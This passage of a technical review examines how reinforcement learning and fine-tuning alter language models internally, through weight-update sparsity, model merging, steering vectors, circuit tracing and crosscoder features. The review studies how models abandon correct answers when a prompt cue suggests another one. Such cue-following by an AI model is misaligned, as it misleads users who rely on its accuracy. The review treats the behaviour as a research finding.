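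They call their account the three-gate theory. First, each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's answers only slightly, even without a KL penalty, because the algorithm also caps the size of each change. Second, the structure that pretraining built into the network steers these steps away from the principal directions. Third, bfloat16 rounding hides the smallest changes, so the larger ones stand out.

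The mathematics supports the second claim only in part. If an update has size $\|\Delta W\|_2$ and the gap in strength between the top $k$ pieces and the rest is $\gamma_k$, then the principal directions turn by an angle $\Theta$ that satisfies

$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\gamma_k}$$

An update one twentieth the size of the gap can turn the principal directions by at most about 3 degrees. But this bound applies to any small update, including one from supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning in particular avoids those directions. That part of the theory rests on experiments.

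In several models, reinforcement learning barely changed the strengths $\sigma_i$ or the principal directions, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. One comparison used models with similar mathematics scores, but their weights could still have changed by different amounts, and a larger change would distort the matrix more whatever its direction.

Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They called a weight "principal" if it was among the largest entries in a version of the matrix rebuilt from only its strongest components. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. Rounding could produce the same pattern, because a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. Many of the principal weights that did change were small. Excluding these further reduced the overlap between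 principal and changed weights, as would also be expected from rounding.

Zhu and colleagues also altered the geometry directly. They rotated some of the attention matrices in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the network's output, then trained it. In the rotated layers, the positions of the changed weights matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while in the other layers they still matched. Zhu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. But the rotation also changes the weight at every position, so a pattern that came only from the sizes of the weights would disappear too.

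The changed positions form stripes along whole rows or columns, and five runs with different data and algorithms produced similar stripes. This pattern is harder to attribute to rounding, unless those rows and columns contain smaller weights. It seems likely that training favors certain rows and columns for reasons other than weight size, but nobody has yet cleanly separated the two effects.

Nor does the preference decide whether training works. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model while freezing different sets of weights:

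| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | Average score after 320 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 |
| Small weights | 59% | 56.7 |
| Small or non-principal weights | 74% | 56.2 |
| Non-principal weights | 50% | 55.4 |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3 |
| Principal weights | 50% | 53.8 |

The results roughly match the order the theory predicts, and training only the principal weights did worst. But it still scored less than four points below full training, and training a random selection of weights did about as well as training the non-principal ones. Reinforcement learning can apparently produce similar improvements by changing many different sets of weights.

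### The same weights, moved in different directions

Model merging combines models that share a starting point by adding or averaging their weight changes. Wu and colleagues (not the team behind *The Invisible Leash*) found that it works badly after reinforcement learning, although it should be easy if different runs adjust the same subnetwork. They averaged two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models that had scored 72.5% and 80.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The merged model scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the model both had started from. Two supervised models merged well, reaching 71.9%, but one of them had dropped to 45.5% during fine-tuning, so the merge may have worked largely because averaging reduced that damage.

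To find out why, Wu and colleagues compared the directions of the updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In nearly every layer, the similarity between the two reinforcement learning models' updates was close to 0. This is compatible with the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions.

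The counts for the 7-billion-parameter pair fit this explanation. One model had changed 14.3% of its weights and the other 23.3%, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 3.3%. The actual overlap was 11.5%, more than three times as much. But the two models had moved 5.6% of all the weights, or 49% of the overlap, in opposite directions, which is about the share expected if the directions were unrelated.

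However, a mathematics model and a coding model built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter base had both changed 18.5% of the weights, and only about a tenth of those changes had opposite signs. The two models might agree this closely because they shared part of their training history, although Wu and colleagues list only the common base. The orthogonality result may therefore depend on which models researchers choose.

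Wu and colleagues suggest that independent runs strengthen different circuits for the same task. The weights alone can't establish this, because nearly orthogonal updates could also come from runs that strengthened the same circuit amid a lot of noise. Suppose that 5% of each update's squared length came from a change both runs shared, that this change produced all the improvement, and that the rest was unrelated drift. The cosine similarity would be only 0.05, even though both models had improved in the same way.

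### Training only a few parameters

One way to find out how much of an update matters is to allow only a very small one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

At rank 1, $A$ is a single column and $B$ is a single row, which still adds up to about 3 million trainable numbers across an 8-billion-parameter model. According to Zhu and colleagues, John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found that reinforcement learning at rank 1 can match full training. Full training produces updates of nearly full rank, so most of the directions in those updates are probably unnecessary.

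Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, restricted training further. They froze every weight and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer, which they added to the activations on every problem. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on test problems rose from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% after full training. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained and tested on MATH, reached 51% with the vectors and 44% with full training, perhaps because training fewer parameters reduces overfitting.

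The starting score of 1% probably exaggerates the gain in mathematical ability. The reward counted an answer only if the model put it inside a special box command, which a base model is unlikely to do. The vectors also fell 5 to 7 points short of full training in several cases. A rank-4 LoRA closed most of these gaps. Its effect depends on the activations it receives, so it can differ between problems.

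Sinii and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the reasoning skills, but they explicitly assume that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. That assumption is partly right, because a constant vector contains no information about the particular problem, so the original weights must do all the computation specific to it. But a vector can also activate previously inactive units, whose outputs can then reach later layers in combinations the base model never used. The experiment is therefore better evidence against large amounts of new machinery than against new combinations of existing parts.

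*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a single vector at one layer at a time and found that, at many layers, the vector recovered a substantial part of the gain from full training. The effect of an early vector spread out as it moved through the network and ended up nearly orthogonal to the vectors learned at later layers. Interventions in very different directions thus produced similar improvements, which is another reason not to infer different abilities from orthogonal updates.

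The smallest updates come from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. In its tests on harder problems, performance averaged over six mathematics benchmarks rose as follows:

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training just 13 parameters gave the instruction-tuned model about two thirds of the gain from full training, while training 196 gave the mathematics model less than a third. On AIME 2024, the mathematics model reached 20% with 196 parameters, 30% with about 100,000 and 40% with full training. AIME has only 30 problems, so these scores are noisy, but they suggest that tiny updates can't always replace larger ones.

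On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned model scores 76% before training in one of the paper's set-ups and 88% in another, where the figure comes from earlier work. Differences in prompting and answer format could therefore account for much of the well-known rise from 76% to 91%. The paper suggests that training may need to change only the model's style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems during pretraining.

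These tiny updates act along the two strongest singular directions of each weight matrix, which ordinary reinforcement learning avoids, according to Zhu and colleagues. They also reported that PiSSA, another method that targets the principal directions, did no better than LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. Both findings can be true because the three-gate theory describes where unrestricted training tends to change the weights, and an update along other directions can still improve a model.

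### Why small changes can have large effects

Small weight changes don't show that a model is using only old mechanisms. Suppose a unit adds up 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1, and becomes active only when the weighted sum exceeds zero. In the base model, the sum is −0.2, so the unit is inactive. If training raises each weight by 0.00008, the sum rises by about 0.33 and the unit becomes active. Later parts of the model that depend on the unit now receive a signal they didn't receive before. That signal could recombine old mechanisms or complete a new one, and the weight changes could be equally small in either case.

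Large changes can also leave a computation exactly as it was. An attention head produces a set of intermediate values $V$ and then applies an output matrix $W_O$. The rotation that Zhu and colleagues used multiplies both by a matrix $R$ for which $RR^\top$ is the identity, so the two rotations cancel:

$$(VR)(W_O R)^\top = V R R^\top W_O^\top = V W_O^\top$$

The rotation can change nearly every weight in these matrices, making the head's update sparsity close to zero, without changing the head's output for any input.

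## Circuits compared before and after training

Researchers find the circuit that performs a task in the original model and the one that performs it in the trained model, then check whether they match. This helps show whether training changed what the model computes, which comparing weights doesn't reveal. On simple tasks, the circuits mostly match. Studies of reasoning models have reported new attention heads after training, but their methods can yield "new" heads even when no weight has changed.

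### How to find a circuit and compare it

Path patching is a finer version of activation patching that changes only the connection between two components. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.8. A researcher replaces what one attention head sends to the output with what it sends on a scrambled prompt, and the probability falls to 0.2. The connection's score is the relative change in probability, (0.2 − 0.8)/0.8 = −0.75, so the connection matters a great deal. Researchers uncover the circuit by working backwards from the output to the important heads, and then to the components that feed them.

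A large model has too many connections to test one at a time, so many studies use edge attribution, which estimates all their effects together. Let $O$ be what one component contributes to another component's input $H$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Removing the contribution changes the loss by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O \rangle$$

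The gradient $\nabla_H \mathcal{L}$ measures how fast the loss changes with each number in $H$. If $O$ is (2, 0) and the gradient is (−0.1, 0.3), removing the connection raises the loss by about 0.2. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate this effect for every connection. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, so it can be badly wrong for connections with large effects.

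The highest-scoring components form a candidate circuit. Researchers then ablate everything else and measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the model's accuracy that remains.

Researchers can take the circuit found in the original model and test it in the trained model, or search the trained model for its own circuit and compare the two lists of components. They can also run both models on the same prompt and copy activations from the trained model into the original. If the original then does better, the copied activations carry some of the improvement. This result also implies that the two models encode the information in compatible ways, since otherwise the original's later layers couldn't use it.

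### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

The idea that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms comes in large part from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which studied how language models keep track of which object is in which box. Each prompt placed seven objects in seven lettered boxes ("The apple is in Box F"), then ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The paper compared the base model Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it: Vicuna-7B, trained on user conversations; Goat-7B, trained on arithmetic with LoRA; and FLoat-7B, trained on the same arithmetic data without LoRA. Training on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%.

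Path patching in Llama-7B found 90 relevant heads, and the 72 that remained after removing those that contributed little work in four groups. Structure readers collect information around an earlier mention of the box's letter. Position detectors act at the letter in the final sentence and determine the right object's position in the list. Position transmitters carry that position to the last token, and value fetchers use it to attend to the object and output its name.

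To test whether the middle groups carry a position, Prakash and colleagues copied those groups' activations from a prompt about the third box into a prompt with different letters and objects, where the correct answer was the first object. The model tended to name the third object instead. The evidence for the structure readers is weaker because it comes only from where those heads attend.

The researchers then ran the same 72 heads in every model, with all other heads ablated:

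| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Llama's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Llama's circuit keeps 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. But it explains much less of the improvement from fine-tuning. In Goat, the original heads gained 7 points, while the full model gained 16, and the other 9 points depend on heads outside the original circuit. A new search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original ones. The added heads played the same roles as the old ones, so fine-tuning amplified the original method, even though most of the heads in the larger circuits were not in Llama's circuit.

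To locate the improvement, researchers copied activations from the tuned models into Llama. With the tuned value fetchers' output, Llama matched the tuned models' full accuracy. But value fetchers write the answer almost directly to the output, so their activations already include the benefit of every improvement earlier in the network. Copying the position transmitters' output also raised Llama's accuracy substantially, and this is better evidence because Llama's own value fetchers still had to use the copied position to find the object. The tuned models apparently produce a clearer position signal, in a form that the base model can already use.

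### From wrappers to reused circuits

Jain, Kirk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). Some of their small transformers came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a network's weights, so they knew the original mechanism exactly. Fine-tuning rarely altered that mechanism and usually added a "wrapper", a minimal change on top of the old ability that could make it seem lost. When the researchers then trained the model on a task that needed the old ability, the ability returned after only a few updates.

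Both studies predate today's reasoning models, and neither tested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) have since followed one circuit through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They studied why models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B." In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they replaced the outputs of eight attention heads with those heads' outputs on the same prompt without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers across four kinds of cue, while doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

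Gupta and colleagues restored the base model's query weights, which determine what a head attends to, and its output weights, which determine what the head outputs. The model's behaviour barely changed. If post-training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their old weights should have made the model less likely to follow cues.

Fine-tuning did change when the circuit operates. Most base models already followed cues in plain text, but in the chat format of an assistant, most of them rarely answered correctly to begin with, so they had few correct answers to abandon. The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, it then followed cues at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples, and resetting the same kind of circuit (eight heads found in another version of Llama) undid 54%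 to 73% of the changed answers. This is a simple case of recombination, because an old circuit started to operate in a new setting.

Reinforcement learning then amplified the effect. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 are open model families whose developers published checkpoints from before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. In 12 of 13 comparisons, cues shifted the model further towards the wrong answer after that stage. For one pair of checkpoints from each family, the researchers swapped the two checkpoints' attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved the cue's effect on each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to its effect on the other.

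The experiment failed one test that the researchers set in advance, because some random sets of layers in Tulu had just as large an effect. Those sets included a layer with an important head from the circuit, and new random sets without that layer moved the effect by less than 30%. Because the researchers copied back only some of the heads' weights, post-training may also have changed the heads in other ways. The experiment is still stronger evidence than a matching list of components, because exchanging one part of the computation transferred most of the change in behaviour.

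### New heads in reasoning models

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, reached a different conclusion about reasoning models. They used edge attribution on competition mathematics to compare circuits, with Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters as the originals and DeepSeek's distilled models of the same sizes as the trained versions. After distillation, the circuit kept about two thirds of its original heads and all its original MLPs, but it also included many heads that were not in the original circuit, which they call "emergent".

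Park and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model themselves. Under supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, about half of the emergent heads appeared within 100 steps, and most of them stayed. GRPO produced fewer emergent heads, which appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated, and the final set was small. They concluded that supervised training builds new pathways, while GRPO mainly makes better use of existing ones.

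The contrast did not hold in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO also added many heads after step 500, at one fifth of the learning rate used for Qwen. The small number of new heads in Qwen therefore can't be a general property of GRPO or of low learning rates. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama had more room to improve because it started out weaker at mathematics.

To find out whether the emergent heads matter, they set the output of about five to ten heads in the distilled models to zero. The scores below are percentages, and AMC is an easier competition than AIME:

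| Heads switched off | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the original's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

These results don't show that the emergent heads are especially important. The smaller model solved one fewer AIME problem out of 30 without them, and switching off heads from the original model's circuit lowered its AMC score more. The larger model did better on AIME without its emergent heads. In the Qwen model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, switching off about ten emergent heads often reduced scores nearly to zero. But switching off trivia heads had the same effect on the small distilled model, so a collapse in scores doesn't prove that the heads are specialised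 for reasoning.

Setting a head's output to zero also removes its average output, which later layers may depend on for every prompt. In a pilot test, Park and colleagues instead replaced heads' outputs with their averages. Doing this to five emergent heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, as did doing it to five heads from the original model's circuit.

The label "emergent" also depends on a cut-off. The researchers kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections for each circuit, then filtered them with a threshold of 0.1. A head can therefore count as emergent because one connection rose from 0.09 to 0.11. A head that was already in the circuit doesn't count, even if it becomes far more important. When the researchers went back to the original model and halved the output of the heads that later emerged under GRPO, its AIME score fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, which suggests that some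 of those heads were already active before training.

Park and colleagues also traced the two circuits on different texts, using openings such as "We'll use Python to help us" for the original model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model. Some of the difference between the circuits may therefore come from the style of the answer. They also found a large difference within a single model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length or answers directly depending on the prompt. It used many more heads when it answered directly, although its weights were the same in both modes. A fairer test would trace the original and reasoning models on the same text.

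Another problem with the distillation results is that the smaller distilled and Instruct models are separate descendants of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The comparison is therefore between two differently post-trained models, rather than one model before and after training.

### Stronger connections after online reinforcement learning

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured the whole distribution of edge attribution scores instead of listing heads. They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and the same model after further training. That training used GRPO in two pairs, PPO (another online, or on-policy, method, older than GRPO) in one, and DPO (an offline method) in the fourth.

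They calculated three quantities. Activation intensity is the average absolute score of a connection. Entropy is higher when the scores are more varied, and kurtosis is higher when a few connections have extreme scores. On GSM8K, the results were:

| Starting model and training | Change in intensity | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, GRPO | +13% | 0.14 → 0.32 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral, PPO | +20% | 0.17 → 0.27 | 316 → 218 |
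| R1-distilled Qwen, GRPO | +15% | 0.16 → 0.26 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | −1% | 0.11 → 0.13 | 781 → 673 |

The figures cover the first half of an average-length answer, except those for the distilled model, which cover a shorter excerpt because of memory limits. The pattern was less regular on other data. On a set of college mathematics problems, the intensity of DeepSeekMath's connections fell in three of four settings.

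Zhang and colleagues attribute the increases to online sampling. They argue that a model that tries many answers has to use pathways that were nearly inactive after supervised training. They also varied the sampling temperature during training, and the effects fit this explanation. But only one pair used DPO, and it also differed from the others in its starting model and training data.

The scores are compatible with amplification, since the same connections could have become stronger. But they don't show what any connection does, so a new mechanism is also possible. The researchers also analysed only questions that both models answered correctly, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the problems that the model learned to solve during reinforcement learning.

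### Which heads remain in the circuit

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to make models forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also leaves more of a circuit intact. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, then trained the fine-tuned model further with a variant of GRPO. To find each circuit, they copied attention heads' activations from the model's run on an altered question into its run on the original. They trained a mask to choose as few heads as possible while still making the answer change to match the altered question.

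The original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads. After supervised fine-tuning, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 and included 68%. A random choice of 265 heads would include about 46% of the original circuit, and a random choice of 296 would include about 51%, so the supervised model's overlap is only slightly better than chance. To know whether training replaced the missing heads, one would also need to know how well two circuit searches on the unchanged model agree.

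"Preservation" may be the wrong word for the other result, because reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. At least 16% of the original heads must have left the circuit during supervised fine-tuning and rejoined it later. Reinforcement learning may have restored their old role, or the heads may have kept it throughout and the first search missed them.

The reinforcement learning model forgot less even though its outputs had drifted further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. This conflicts with the close link between drift and forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues reported, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied only one model. They also found almost no relation, under either method, between a head's original importance and how much its place in the circuit changed.

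Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning more directly, by training the same model on the same mathematics problems with similar settings. Reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics slightly and harmed its other skills less than supervised fine-tuning did. Both methods changed the query and key weights most. These weights determine which tokens attention heads attend to. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that swapping only the queries between two OLMo-2 checkpoints moved the cue's effect more than halfway toward its value in the other checkpoint.

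Supervised fine-tuning also changed the MLPs in the middle layers more than GRPO did, and Rajani and colleagues suspected that this caused the loss of knowledge. When they froze parts of the model to test this, results improved on one set of difficult science questions but got worse on other benchmarks. Their subtitle claims that GRPO amplifies capabilities and supervised fine-tuning replaces them, but they describe the evidence as preliminary.

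### Three ways to train a refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested how the training method affects the circuit that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. One version of each model learned from example answers, and another from answers that first reasoned about whether the request was safe. They trained a third with ORPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Patching between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts then showed which late components promoted refusal (a positive effect) or suppressed it (a negative one):

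| Model | Example answers | Answers with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head suppresses refusal (−0.33) | One MLP promotes it (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Even effects (+0.24 to +0.47) | One MLP suppresses it (−0.44), another promotes it (+0.25) | Even effects (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs promote it | One MLP suppresses it (−0.36) | Late MLPs promote it (one by +0.48) |

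Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning produces a distinct kind of circuit in all three models. Individual MLPs stand out in each model, but the most influential one promotes refusal in Llama and suppresses it in the other two, so the models are very unlikely to share one new mechanism. The ORPO versions also used a different training dataset, with 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000.

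Some of the rankings are also unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the order of components stayed much the same in the Gemma model given reasoning training (a correlation of 0.93), but not in the Gemma models trained on example answers (0.45) or with ORPO (0.39). Running the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions changed its response to 18 of the 256 harmless prompts.

This comparison is between trained models, so it can't distinguish new components from old ones that training put to use. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) follows models from pretraining on simple copying tasks through fine-tuning to refuse one of those tasks. Refusal depended on the components that had mattered most for copying after pretraining. Fine-tuning therefore reused the core of the old circuit, which isn't much like adding a wrapper that only adjusts how the model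 reads out the circuit's result. In some models, sharing components apparently also caused refusals of tasks they should have performed.

### From one answer to a long solution

Most of these experiments examine a single word or option letter, or the opening of an answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, and a circuit that largely determines the result of a short test can matter much less in a long response. Gupta and colleagues found that their cue-following circuit played only a modest role when models answered in their own words. Cues also misled Tulu-3-8B less often when it reasoned first than when it answered at once. The rate fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions, where the model couldn't recompute the answer.

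An unchanged circuit can still contribute to a large gain in ability. Suppose a solution requires ten independent lookups like those in the box task. All ten would succeed about 1.6% of the time at Llama's accuracy of 66%, and about 14% of the time at Goat's 82%, with the same method for each lookup.

The box task also can't test whether training has taught a model when to use that method. The researcher chooses which box to ask about, and the prompt ends where the lookup has to happen. In a long solution, the model itself has to recognise that it needs an earlier result, find it and use it. Training could add these abilities without altering any of the four groups of heads.

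## Internal features compared before and after training

Comparing features covers more of a model at once than tracing a circuit, which requires researchers to pick a task first and so can miss changes that affect other tasks. Researchers break the model's activations from before and after training into thousands of features and look for those that have appeared, disappeared or changed in strength. But they have to choose how to divide the activations into features, and that choice can make an old feature look new or a new one look old.

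### One dictionary for two models

The simplest comparison applies a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the base model to the trained model's activations. This shows which known features have become more or less active, but it can't reveal new ones. If training has created a direction that the SAE lacks, that direction may end up in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. The SAE may also represent the new direction as a mixture of old features, which would look like amplification. Separate SAEs for the two models avoid this bias but are hard to compare, because their features have no shared order and may divide the same activations differently.

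A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models. It reads their activations on the same text $x$ and calculates one activity $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$, but it gives the feature a separate direction in each model:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

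Here $\tilde{h}$ stands for the rebuilt activations and $b$ for a constant. If a feature helps rebuild only the chat model's activations, the length of its direction in the base model should shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, used these lengths to sort features into base-only, shared and chat-only.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many chat-only features are false. The problem comes from the penalty that keeps the number of active features low:

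$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

This penalty can erase a weak feature. In a simplified case where a feature's activity is fixed at 1 and its true strength in one of the models is $c$, the crosscoder learns the length $d$ that minimises $(c-d)^2 + \lambda d$. The minimum is at $d = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that value is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets a length of 0.75 in the chat model and zero in the base model. It looks unique to the chat model, although training only made it five times stronger. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

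The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same text. If both directions have length 1, the penalty is $f(1+1)$ for a single shared feature and $f + f$ for two separate ones, so it doesn't favor keeping the feature whole. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

To detect both problems, they took each chat-only feature and calculated how much of it the base model's activations contain:

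$$\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \right\|^2$$

They solved this twice. They first set $y_i$ to the base model's reconstruction error, where a shrunken feature would remain, and then to its reconstruction, where other features might already account for the feature. They divided each $\beta$ by the corresponding value for the chat model, which gives a ratio near zero if the feature is absent from the base model. They required ratios below 0.2 for the error and 0.5 for the reconstruction.

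In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, most of the crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and puts no penalty on length. Splitting a shared feature in two uses up two places among the active features instead of one, which discourages splitting. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the test. When the researchers compared equal numbers of features from the two crosscoders, BatchTopK also gave more genuinely chat-specific ones at every threshold they used. These included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. Chat training therefore seems to add some features, although a ratio just under 0.2 still allows for a weak counterpart in the base model.

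### Formatting changes first

A crosscoder compares two models, while a training run produces a whole series of checkpoints. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all its checkpoints, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. Each feature keeps the same direction throughout, so they could measure its drift as the change in its average activity $\bar{a}_f$ between the start and the final checkpoint $T$:

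$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

They applied it to 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems, starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. About ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. Those that became more active respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Those that became less active respond to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text. The largest drift at layer 27 of 28 was more than four times the largest at layer 6, so the change was concentrated near the output.

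The researchers then added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations and graded its answers in three ways:

| Model | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

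Steering did at least as well as training on all three measures. But training had mainly taught the model to put its answer where the grader checked for it. Accuracy counting correct answers in any format rose by only three points, well within the margin of error, so steering had almost no gain in mathematical ability to reproduce. Doubling the steering strength reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

Du and colleagues also looked for features behind the calculation itself. They selected features using four criteria, including whether they were active in the starting model's rare correct solutions and whether they distinguished hard problems from trivial ones. Removing these features from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But activating the calculation features in the starting model recovered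 only about 6 of the roughly 34 points that training had added in that comparison. That is less than a fifth, so the paper's summary claim that steering recovers around 80% of the gain can't apply to calculation.

In the trained model, the calculation features stayed active throughout a solution, while in the starting model they faded. Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on sustaining these features. However, they got the 6 points by holding the features at a fixed level, which also sustains them. Either the right level varies between steps, or training also changed something else.

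Another 2,000 steps of training at a constant learning rate raised mathematical accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format, and nearly every answer then used the required format. The model learned the formatting much earlier, since about 86% of the total strengthening of features took place in the first 50 steps of training. Studies of short runs may find mostly formatting changes because they stop too soon.

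The researchers tested whether training had made unsolvable problems solvable, using 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and got right after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But its success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so these problems were never far beyond its ability. Worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached through training. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples closed only about a third of the gap between the untrained and trained models.

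The SAE leaves about half of the activation variance unexplained, and a new feature could be in that half. The count of ten features also includes only large changes. By the end of training, the active features overlapped by only 72% with those active before it, so many other features must have changed a little.

### The same concepts in a different order

Researchers can list most of the concepts a model needs for tic-tac-toe and label every position, whereas nobody has a complete list for mathematics. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play the game. The trained models chose the best move 27% to 76% of the time. Models without this training chose it 0.4% to 8.0% of the time when forced to use the same answer format, so formatting explains little of the gain.

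To find out which concepts the models represent, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the board from a model's activations. They scored each probe by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The probes for whose turn it is, how far the game has progressed and whether the position is legal scored 1.000 both before and after training. Scores for concepts with room for improvement, such as whether a player must block or can win, hardly changed, and one fell from 0.861 to 0.856.

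The prominence of each concept did change. The researchers reduced the activations to two dimensions and calculated an F-statistic, which is larger when a concept separates the positions more cleanly. At layer 12, in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the F-statistic for whose turn it is fell from 5,285 to 316, while the F-statistic for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330. The exact values depend on the projection, which distorts distances, so the probes are more reliable evidence.

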